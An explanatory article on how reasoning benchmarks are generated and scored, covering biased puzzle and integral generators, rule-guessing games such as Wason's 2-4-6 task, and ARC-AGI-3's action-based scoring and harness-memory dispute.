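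They counted the effect in an existing dataset. Treating expressions such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B) as the same solution pattern, they found 114 patterns for puzzles with three or four numbers. Of these, 18 could not solve any puzzle in a sample of 10,000 training puzzles, and 36 could not solve any of the 1,000 test puzzles. Two other generators wrongly rejected any puzzle whose solution has a fraction as an intermediate result, such as 8 / (3 − 8 / 3) = 24, which is hard even for people.

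The under-produced patterns include some of the hardest. Park and colleagues trained small language models on a balanced set of puzzles and measured how often their answers were right for each pattern. The smallest model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, but 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a combination of the other three, as in A / (B − C / D). A model can therefore get a high average score on the usual puzzles and still be weak at patterns those puzzles rarely contain.

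Their corrected procedure chooses the pattern first:

1. Pick one of the 114 patterns.
2. Draw its numbers independently from 1 to 99.
3. Keep the puzzle if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99.
4. Repeat until the pattern has 4,000 different puzzles or the program has tried 10 million combinations.

Fifteen patterns yielded fewer than 4,000 puzzles. A × B × C yielded 315, because only 315 combinations of three numbers multiply to 99 or less. Of these, 241 include a 1, so most are effectively two-number multiplications. For A × B × C × D, 10 million draws produced 188 of the 340 possible puzzles.

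Sampling evenly also doesn't ensure that a solver needs the intended pattern. A problem generated from 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 to test multiplication can also be solved by addition, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

### What a fast generator has to leave out

Sampling evenly over patterns changes how often problems appear. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved that some fast generators also have to leave out some problems entirely. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable.

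If the answer is yes, a satisfying assignment is a short proof of it. If the answer is no, there may be no comparable proof. The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ, which means that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of any kind. The argument then runs as follows:

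1. The generator produces both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, always with the correct label.
2. It is fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's size. It can therefore use only a limited number of random bits.
3. Anyone who has those bits can rerun the generator and get the same formula with the same label. The bits are therefore a short proof of the label, even if nobody kept them.
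4. If the generator could produce every formula, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP.
5. If NP and coNP differ, the generator therefore never produces some unsatisfiable formulas.

Each formula it does produce has a short proof of its answer, whether satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The problem of deciding them is therefore in both NP and coNP, and if the two classes differ, no problem in both is as hard as 3-SAT in general.

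A designer can make an unsatisfiable formula by including all eight possible clauses on three hidden variables and then adding random clauses. The label is certain to be correct, but a program can find the contradiction by checking every group of three variables, and a formula with 100 variables has only 161,700 such groups. This method never produces unsatisfiable formulas whose contradictions all involve many variables.

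The last step rests on an unproved assumption, since a proof that NP and coNP differ would also settle whether P equals NP.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to tests that use only solvable instances. For 3-SAT, naive planting can generate every satisfiable formula, because the designer might happen to pick one of its solutions and then exactly its clauses. The designer therefore only has to worry about how often each formula appears. Yehuda and colleagues note that nobody knows whether every problem in NP has a fast generator that can produce all its solvable instances.

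The theorem also doesn't show what share of formulas a fast generator misses. It would hold even if the share were tiny, so the paper's description of fast generators as "hopelessly biased" goes further than the proof. The theorem doesn't show that the remaining problems are easy in practice either. Deciding whether a number has a factor below a given limit is in both NP and coNP, but no fast algorithm for conventional computers is known. Yehuda and colleagues did construct an extreme case, an artificial NP-hard problem for which the first bit of almost any large instance from a fast generator reveals the label.

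A designer can avoid the theorem's limit by giving up speed or labels. A generator that runs a slow solver on each random formula can cover every formula, but only at small sizes. One that draws random formulas without labelling them is fast and also covers every formula. The verifier can still check any solution a model submits, but not a bare reply of "unsatisfiable".

Yehuda and colleagues also experimented with an NP-complete problem about database queries, which asks whether every result of one query must also be a result of another, whatever the database contains. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and turned each into 99 more by making changes that preserve the label. A neural network trained on such pairs scored 94.2% on new pairs from the same procedure. It did worse on a complete set of about 537 million small pairs, even though always answering "no"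 would have scored above 90% there. It did worse still on 250,000 larger pairs that the researchers drew directly and labelled with the theorem prover.

This shows that testing a model on its own generator's output can overstate its ability, but it isn't a direct test of the theorem. The larger pairs were at the top of the size range used in training, so size may explain part of the drop.

### Integrals from derivatives

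A designer can create an integration problem by writing down a random function, differentiating it, and asking the system to integrate the result. Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative is the given one. This is hard, and many simple functions, such as exp(x²), have no integral that can be written with the usual functions. Differentiation, by contrast, follows simple rules and always succeeds.

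Lample and Charton compared three generators:

- The forward generator drew random functions, integrated them with a program called SymPy, and discarded those that SymPy couldn't solve.
- The backward generator differentiated random functions.
- The third generator used integration by parts, a rule that derives a new integral from a known one.

The forward problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50, while the backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21. Differentiation usually lengthens an expression, so a short random function gives a long problem. Simple problems with long answers are rare in the backward set. For example, the integral of x³ sin(x) contains 15 operations, and a random generator is very unlikely to produce exactly that expression.

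Lample and Charton then trained the same type of small transformer on different sets. The table shows the models' accuracy on new problems from each generator. A problem counts as solved if any of the model's 50 best guesses was right.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
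| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A model trained on integration problems generated backward solved nearly all new problems of the same kind but only about a quarter of those generated forward. Lample and Charton attribute this gap to the model learning that integration tends to shorten expressions, which is true only of the backward set.

The choice of test set also affects comparisons with other software. On 500 backward problems, the model's first guess was right 98.4% of the time, while Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, solved 84.0% within 30 seconds per problem. Davis (2019) objected in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* that this shows an advantage only on very long expressions with much shorter integrals. A comparison on the forward set would have been unfair, since that set contains only problems that a conventional program had already solved.

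Davis also pointed out that every test problem had a solution. Most complicated random functions have no integral of the required kind. On those, the model would return a wrong answer, while Mathematica would usually return no answer. A verifier can catch wrong answers by differentiating them, but *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) notes that this check depends on good software for simplifying expressions.

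Some solvable problems almost never appear in any of the three sets. Davis's example is sin²(exp(exp(x))) + cos²(exp(exp(x))), which looks difficult but always equals 1. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, describe a less obvious gap. Differentiating 1/log(x) gives −1/(x log²(x)), which raises the power of the logarithm in the denominator from one to two. A backward generator produces a single power, as in 1/(x log(x)), only if its random answer contains log(log(x)).

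Barket and colleagues closed this gap with a more structured backward generator. By a theorem of Liouville, an integral that can be written with the usual functions must be an expression of the same kind as the problem plus multiples of logarithms. Their generator builds random answers in this form, taking some of the logarithms from the answer's denominator, and then differentiates them to get the problems. The labels remain certain, but the designers have to decide what a realistic problem looks like, and they relied on one author's experience of what users of such software usually need.

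### Remedies and their costs

Designers have four main ways to correct a biased generator.

| Remedy | What the designer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Keeps a problem that can arise in s ways with probability 1/s | Counting the ways and discarding many draws |
| Even sampling over patterns | Makes the same number of problems for each solution pattern | Listing the patterns, some of which yield few problems |
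| Mixing forward and backward sets | Combines problems from several generators | Solving the forward problems |
| Solver filtering | Runs a solver on each problem and keeps those that meet a condition | Solver time, which limits the size of the problems |

Rejection sampling is the most exact method, since it makes every problem that the generator can reach equally likely. In the subset-sum example, the designer would keep the target 130 half the time and 122 every time. In Countdown, the designer would keep "reach 10 with 1, 2, 3 and 4" at most once in 120 draws. Counting the ways to generate a problem is feasible for small puzzles. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) calculates that six given numbers allow about 31 million arrangements, which a program can search. But Countdown with any number of inputs is NP-complete, and counting all solutions is at least as hard as finding out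 whether one exists. Even when all problems are equally likely, most of them may be easy.

Sampling evenly across patterns guarantees that the test includes hard ones, but the number of patterns grows quickly as puzzles use more numbers. Park and colleagues counted 558 patterns for five numbers and 3,494 for six, and for six numbers they tested only one puzzle per pattern.

For integration, mixing forward problems into the training set raised accuracy on the forward test from 56.1% to 94.3%. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) combines six generators. There is no obvious correct proportion for such a mixture, and it will still lack problems that none of its generators produce. Mixed sets can also contain near-copies. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) warns that many generated integrals differ only in their coefficients, so a test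 problem may closely match one from training. Where no solver exists, as with the planning problems of Zhou and colleagues, the forward problems may also have wrong answers.

Filtering with a solver can remove problems that are too easy or have several solutions. But keeping only the problems the solver can solve brings back the bias of forward generation. SymPy solved only 30% of Lample and Charton's backward test problems, so this filter would have removed the other 70%, probably including many of the hardest. Keeping only the problems SymPy failed would give a set that is hard for SymPy, but not necessarily for other systems.

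A designer can also leave the sample as it is and report a separate score for each pattern, or weight the scores so that every pattern counts equally. This takes almost no effort, but it works only for patterns that appear in the test often enough to measure. The Countdown test set that Park and colleagues examined was missing 36 patterns, and no weighting could have given a score for those.

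## Games in which the rule must be guessed

In a rule-guessing game the planted answer is a rule. Unlike a formula or an integral, which the solver sees in full, the rule is hidden, and the player has to collect evidence for it by proposing examples and learning which ones fit. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students wrote down further triples, heard whether each one fitted, and announced the rule once they felt highly confident.

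A natural first guess is "even numbers that go up by two". The hidden rule was only that the numbers increase. Four tests show what the player can and cannot learn about the guess:

| Triple | Expected under the guess | Actual reply | The guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | fits | fits | survives |
| 20, 22, 24 | fits | fits | survives |
| 6, 4, 2 | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | survives |
| 1, 2, 3 | doesn't fit | fits | fails |

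Even numbers that go up by two always increase, so a player who tests only such triples will always get a "yes". Testing 6, 4, 2 doesn't help either, because the player already expects a "no". To learn that the rule is broader, the player needs a triple that breaks the guess but still gets a "yes", such as 1, 2, 3. The player might then guess "numbers that go up by a constant amount", which 1, 2, 10 would refute in the same way.

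Six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement, after trying eight triples on average. The 22 who first announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. The successful students proposed about 1.8 triples that conflicted with their stated ideas for each one that agreed, and the others proposed about 0.24.

Psychologists call the habit of seeking agreement confirmation bias, but testing numbers that fit one's own guess isn't always a mistake. If the player guessed "increasing numbers" and the hidden rule was "even numbers that go up by two", then 1, 2, 3 would fit the guess but get a "no", showing that the guess was wrong. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, credit this point to Klayman and Ha, who showed in 1987 that the better strategy depends on whether the guess is narrower or broader than the rule.

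Two older parlour games work the same way. In Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s, the dealer invents a secret rule about which card may follow which, and the others try to work it out by playing cards. In Zendo, the players build small structures from plastic pieces, and the rule determines which structures qualify.

### Many rules fit the same evidence

Examples cannot single out one rule among all possible rules unless they cover every case. There are 1,000 ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10, and a rule can accept or reject each one, so there are 2^1000 possible rules. A player who starts with one example and tests 45 other triples knows the results for 46 of them, which leaves 2^954 rules that fit. If the results fit "increasing numbers" and 7, 8, 9 is untested, then "increasing numbers, except 7, 8, 9" also fits.

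A designer can restrict the space of rules. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four rules that all fit the opening triple. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Someone who knew these four options could find the rule in two tests, starting with 1, 7, 5, which satisfies only the first two. The models didn't have the list, and their success rates with 45 turns ranged from 6% to 73%.

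*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) reports that earlier researchers defined the possible rules in Zendo with a grammar, a set of patterns for building rules out of parts. The 2024 study allows any rule that ordinary language can express, which covers more ideas but leaves no finite list of rules to eliminate.

A preference for simple rules also helps, since it excludes rules like "except 7, 8, 9". But which rules are simple depends on the vocabulary. For example, "only face cards" is short because English has a term for jacks, queens and kings.

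Finally, the designer can score how a proposed rule behaves on new cases. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, does this in a one-player benchmark based on Eleusis. Suppose the hidden rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first accepted card is red. Only red cards can then follow, so "red cards only" gives the same result as the hidden rule for every card the player has seen or can still test, but a verifier that compares wording would reject it.

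The benchmark has a second model translate the guess into code, simulates 100 continuations of the game, and accepts the guess if it agrees with the actual rule on every card. This method can miss differences that appear only in rare sequences, and a bad translation can cause a correct guess to be rejected, but it is still fairer than comparing the wording of the two rules. Designers of simulated worlds with invented physical laws face the same problem of judging guesses.

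### What makes a rule harder to guess

Longer rules are usually harder to guess. Hugging Face rated its 26 card rules by the size and branching of the code that implements them, and success fell as this rating rose, with a correlation of −0.67. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because Hugging Face chose the rating's weights to make the correlation as strong as possible.

A rule's familiarity affects its difficulty separately from its complexity. The models found "only face cards" easier than "only aces, twos and threes", which takes equally complex code. "Only aces" was harder than "only even ranks", although it is the simpler rule, because players see so few aces. A player holds 12 cards from a double deck, and about 36% of random hands contain no ace. A player without an ace cannot get a "yes" that turn, so a fixed number of turns gives less evidence for rules about rare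 cards.

The number of possible answers is easier to control in games with a mathematical hidden state. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 games about sets, sequences, trees and graphs, each with five levels that increase the number of possible answers. As in Lorup's group-testing task, each yes-or-no reply can at best halve the number of candidates, so a player needs at least 20 tests to be sure of finding one rule among a million.

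Fan and colleagues also padded the rules and replies with irrelevant text and gave the games new themes, such as patients in a contact network instead of points in a graph. These changes lowered success moderately. Success dropped much more when the game gave a false reply to the model's second query and corrected it on the next turn. The model still had all the information it needed but had to revise its earlier conclusions.

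Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.5 each solved 74% of the unmodified games, GPT-5.4 solved 49% and Qwen3-max 44%. Fan and colleagues had removed games that earlier models solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, which partly explains the middling scores.

### Searching for a broader category

Language models have very likely read about the 2, 4, 6 task, so Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree of categories. In each game, the planted answer is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three starting examples come from a narrower category inside it, such as "vertebrate". The player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate). On each of up to 20 turns, the player either names three new items and states its current hypothesis, or guesses the rule.

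This recreates Wason's trap. A player who guesses "vertebrates" and tests a trout, a frog and a hawk will get a "yes", but only a test outside that guess, such as three insects, can show that the rule is broader. The main measure is therefore the share of tests that a player expects to fit its own hypothesis. A lower share means more negative testing.

Of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best among those without long written reasoning, solving 41% of 100 games. Among reasoning models, GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 68%, but two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, solved 21% and 12%. The models without long written reasoning expected a "yes" on 66 to 82% of their tests, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Across all 12, models that ran a larger share of tests they expected to get a "no" tended to solve more games (a rank correlation of 0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat also ran more such tests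 when it succeeded, expecting a "yes" on 20% of its tests in games it won and 50% in games it lost.

To see whether the tests exposed wrong hypotheses, Bertolazzi and colleagues had a model classify how each hypothesis related to the true rule. For nearly all the models tested, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its own wrong hypothesis with 59% of its tests, and Llama 4 Maverick did so with 18%.

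Models also failed for reasons other than poor choice of tests. In lost games, they more often held hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the rule, and they often guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of its lost games. "Artifact", the category for man-made things, was by far the hardest answer, and most models found it in at most 30% of games.

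One weakness of the design is that each model also judged its own tests and guesses. Agreement with a human annotator was mostly between 85 and 95%. If one judgement in ten is wrong, about 57% of eight-turn games contain at least one error. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that wrong judgements hardly affected success, but they checked only two per game, so they must have counted many games with errors as error-free.

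The other weakness is that all 100 games have one of five answers: animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. A player who knew this could usually name the right one from the three opening examples, without running any tests. The models were not told the five answers, but a model trained on these games would learn them.

The correlation between negative testing and success doesn't show that one causes the other, since stronger models may simply be better at both. Jhaveri and colleagues tested this more directly in number games by giving models two prompts that psychologists had devised for people, such as an instruction to build a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. Across six reasoning models, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%, and most of the models tested negatively more often. The prompts also usually led to longer reasoning, which may account for part of the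 gain. They helped much less with models that answered without reasoning, and one of the two lowered those models' average.

### Learning a rule from demonstrations

When the player chooses the tests, a failure may come from bad tests or from bad inference. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) remove the choice in *Hero's Journey*, a text adventure in which a warrior has to defeat a guardian. The model reads accounts of earlier fights, mixed with four that follow no pattern, and must work out what a new guardian requires. Each guardian has a class, such as ranger, and a role, such as prophet. The hidden rule takes one of four forms:

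| Form | How class and role determine the weapon |
|---|---|
| Additive | Each contributes a number, and the sum is the weapon's size |
| Compositional | Class sets the size and role sets the colour |
| Conditional | Class decides whether role sets the size or the colour |
| Override | Class sets the size, except that one role always calls for the same weapon |

The same forms also apply to procedures, which makes eight tasks. In the procedures, class and role determine which extra steps the warrior must take, how many, and whether they come before or after buying the weapon.

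Zheng and colleagues worked out, for each form, which demonstrations make the rule identifiable. Under the additive rule, suppose the model has seen that a ranger-prophet needs size 4 and a merchant-berserker needs size 2. These examples share no class or role, so they don't determine the size a ranger-berserker needs. Adding a third example, a merchant-prophet who needs size 3, implies that a ranger adds 1 more than a merchant, so a ranger-berserker needs 2 + 1 = 3. The separate contributions of each class and role remain unknown, because adding 1 to both classes and subtracting 1 from both roles leaves every prediction unchanged.

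This argument works only if the rule is additive, because a table that lists an arbitrary weapon for every combination would fit the three examples equally well. So the identifiability conditions hold only within a restricted family of rules, and a model that isn't told the family has to choose the simpler explanation.

Two measures separate knowing the rule from using it. A judge model rates the rule that the model states in words, and an efficiency score rewards success in few attempts. If there are n possible answers and the model succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

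(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. Success on the third of five attempts gives 0.17, although the paper's worked example gives 0.42. Zheng and colleagues multiply the average efficiency by the success rate.

A player who tries the n answers in random order sometimes succeeds early and averages well above zero. Zero, the published brute-force score, is what such a player gets only with the worst luck. The table adds the average score for random guessing, calculated from the formula, to the published results.

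| Task | Guessing | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, additive | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Weapon, compositional | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Weapon, conditional | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Weapon, override | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Procedure, additive | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Procedure, compositional | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Procedure, conditional | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
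| Procedure, override | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

On three of the four weapon tasks, both models clearly beat guessing and did about as well as people or better. On the fourth, which was conditional, they scored close to chance. On most of the procedural tasks they did worse than a player who tries the possible procedures at random, so failure to find the rule can't fully explain their low scores. Zheng and colleagues limited each reply to 512 tokens, which may have hurt models that reason at length. The human figures come from only seven people.

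Zheng and colleagues also varied how many demonstrations the model saw. On most tasks the score rose until the rule became identifiable and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring the rule. On the conditional weapon task the score peaked earlier and then fell. This is consistent with the models copying a weapon from the demonstrations, since copying works best when there are few weapons to choose from.

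### Does reasoning make induction worse?

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that reasoning models were worse at finding hidden rules. The researchers added special rules to the ordinary rules of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game. In poker, for instance, a hand whose cards alternate between red and black might count as a straight. Models read a transcript of play and stated the rules, and GPT-4o judged whether each statement matched the actual rule.

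Most models found more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65%, while reasoning models stayed below 25%. The pattern was similar in the other games. Two annotators sorted the errors of three reasoning models. The most common error was applying arithmetic to things that aren't quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces, which accounted for 47% of DeepSeek-R1's chess failures. Other errors came from generalising too early or inventing rules. Worked examples, a fixed structure for the reasoning and a 1,000-token limit improved the results.

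The comparison has several problems. Three of the four reasoning models were small, including a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while the general models they were compared with were large. Size doesn't explain the low scores of the fourth reasoning model, OpenAI's o3.

Some transcripts may also fit several rules, because they list only where a piece starts and ends. One special piece moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally, so after a straight step of one square it can land where a knight would. Each piece appears at least three times, but if all its listed moves are of this kind, "moves like a knight" is a valid inference from the transcript that the judge would reject.

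Jin and colleagues also state a theorem that longer reasoning reduces the expected error up to some length and always increases it beyond that. The theorem fails in the simplest case, where every step has the same weight. For example, if each step halves the squared error and adds 0.1 of noise, a squared error of 1 falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and keeps falling towards 0.2.

Jhaveri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised success from 6% to 21% for the smallest model, from 23% to 34% for the middle one and from 33% to 41% for the largest. It helped in these number games even though it made the models run negative tests less often. Together with the word-category results, this makes it unlikely that reasoning harms induction in general. But the newer games let the model choose its own tests, so they don't show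 how current models would do on fixed transcripts like those used in 2025.

### Finding a rule, testing it and acting on it

A score on a rule-guessing game depends on thinking of the right hypothesis, choosing informative tests, carrying out the rule and, in some games, knowing when to answer. In the Eleusis benchmark, a player loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong guess, so it should guess once it is more than two-thirds sure. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds, more than any other model, but came fifth because it waited an average of 4.6 turns to guess after it had the right rule. Most models instead guessed too often. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time.

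Hugging Face separated the two abilities by rescoring the same games as if each model had submitted its current hypothesis every turn without penalty. GPT-5.2 Pro gained more than six points on average, the most of any model.

Lorup's scripted oracle had to guess rules from a fixed series of experiments, and its results showed that good analysis can't make up for badly chosen tests. *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 games in which the player must discover both the rules and the objective, as in ARC-AGI-3.

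To isolate the last step, Zheng and colleagues had models name the right weapon or procedure instead of acting it out. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.10 higher on weapons and 0.27 higher on procedures when it only had to answer, so it often knew what to do but failed to do it efficiently. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.11 lower on procedures when it answered directly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that exploring the game helped the model, but acting also allows several attempts, while answering allows only one. With four options, a player who only guesses would score 0.25 by answering and 0.36 by acting.

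## ARC-AGI-3 and interactive games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games in which the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win, as well as the rules. In a rule-guessing game, the player already knows what counts as a test and what form the answer takes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark and a yearly competition around it, released the games on 25 March 2026.

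ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in a series that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one task. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people took about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 task. The strongest models now score almost as well on the second test as on the first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

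The Foundation believes that training on similar puzzles helped models reach such scores, whether or not the labs intended it. Because a program can check the answers, a lab can have a model invent millions of puzzles, keep the solutions that pass, and train on them. As evidence, the Foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt never mentioned it. This suggests that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that.

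### Games made by hand

At each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and picks one of at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. The prompt tells it only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. In the game ls20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. According to *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player must discover that certain markers rotate the symbol or change its colour, and that each refuelling station works only once. The planted answer is the win condition in the game's code, and the game checks whether the player has met it.

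Designers wrote every game by hand, and no game has a difficulty setting. In its guidelines, the Foundation calls it an "anti-pattern" to build a game around one mechanic that grows in size. Later levels instead combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the Foundation checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too alike.

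This approach avoids two weaknesses of procedural generation, which can produce instances that are merely longer or that are near-copies of one another. However, a designer can't replace a leaked game by drawing a new seed, so the Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 secret. Half of the secret games form the semi-private set, which it uses to test commercial models, and the other half are for the competition.

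Programs helped screen the games for shortcuts. The Foundation rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it allowed a higher rate on opening levels, which serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. Random play is a weaker check than Lorup's naive policies. In a 2025 trial on early versions of the games, the winning entry learned which actions changed the screen, used that to guide its search, and scored 12.58%.

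### Difficulty measured on people

The ARC Prize Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, and a game could qualify only if at least two of them finished all its levels the first time they played it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sums this up as "Humans score 100%."

That slogan means that at least one person beat each game, not that a typical person would. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives counts for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 wins in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l beat it, but only two of 14 beat bp35. Those two wins prove only that bp35 can be solved, as a scripted oracle's success would.

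### Scoring by actions

A model earns credit on a level according to how many actions it needed compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the score is (10/100)² = 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes 1.5 times as many scores 44%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning and running code don't lower the score.

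A model that beats the human figure can earn up to 115% on a level, which can offset a low score on another level. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* report caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the report's text gives 115%.) The game score weights each level by its number, so in a five-level game the first level counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. A model's game score can't exceed the total weight of the levels it finished, so finishing only the first three of five earns at most 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

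The squaring and the weights push weak performances close to zero. A model that finishes only the opening level of each five-level game, with three times as many actions as people, scores 1/9 of 1/15, or 0.7%. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objected that the score is informative mainly near human performance. This is a fair criticism of the early results, since a score of 0.5% could come from a few inefficient wins on opening levels. The scoring also makes later progress look more abrupt. A model that finishes every level with three times as many actions as people scores 11%, and it scores 100% once it matches them.

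At launch, the Foundation also ended a run once the model had used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The lowest credit for a finished level was therefore about 4%, so the example of 10 actions against 100 illustrates the formula but could not have occurred in such a run.

### From below 1% to 100%

Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two later models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). The models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for, or mistook a game for one they knew, as when GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout. Winning a level could also mislead them. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second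 level required pushing objects, and the model never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games. The standard-harness figures for the last two models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results published by the Foundation on 4 December.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Foundation's standard harness | With provider's own memory features |
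|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker systems from stronger ones. In October, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

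### What a model may remember between moves

The gap between the last two columns was the subject of a public dispute. At launch, the Foundation refused to use special harnesses for official scores, arguing that a truly general system would not need task-specific help. It deliberately kept its own setup plain and used the same one for every company. The model's written reply carried over to the next turn, so the model could leave itself notes.

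In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises older material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

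The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the 38.3% is for the public games and the 30.2% is for the harder semi-private ones. If the settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score by the same proportion as its public score, it would have reached about 22%. Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are still not allowed, but general settings open to every customer are fair as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

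Since September the Foundation has reported results under both conditions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness preserves only the notes a model chooses to write, and is used to compare models under one minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, and is used to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it.

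Astra's results show that much of its difficulty came from memory. In the Standard harness it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort. With the adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the lowest score came with reasoning effort set to none. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

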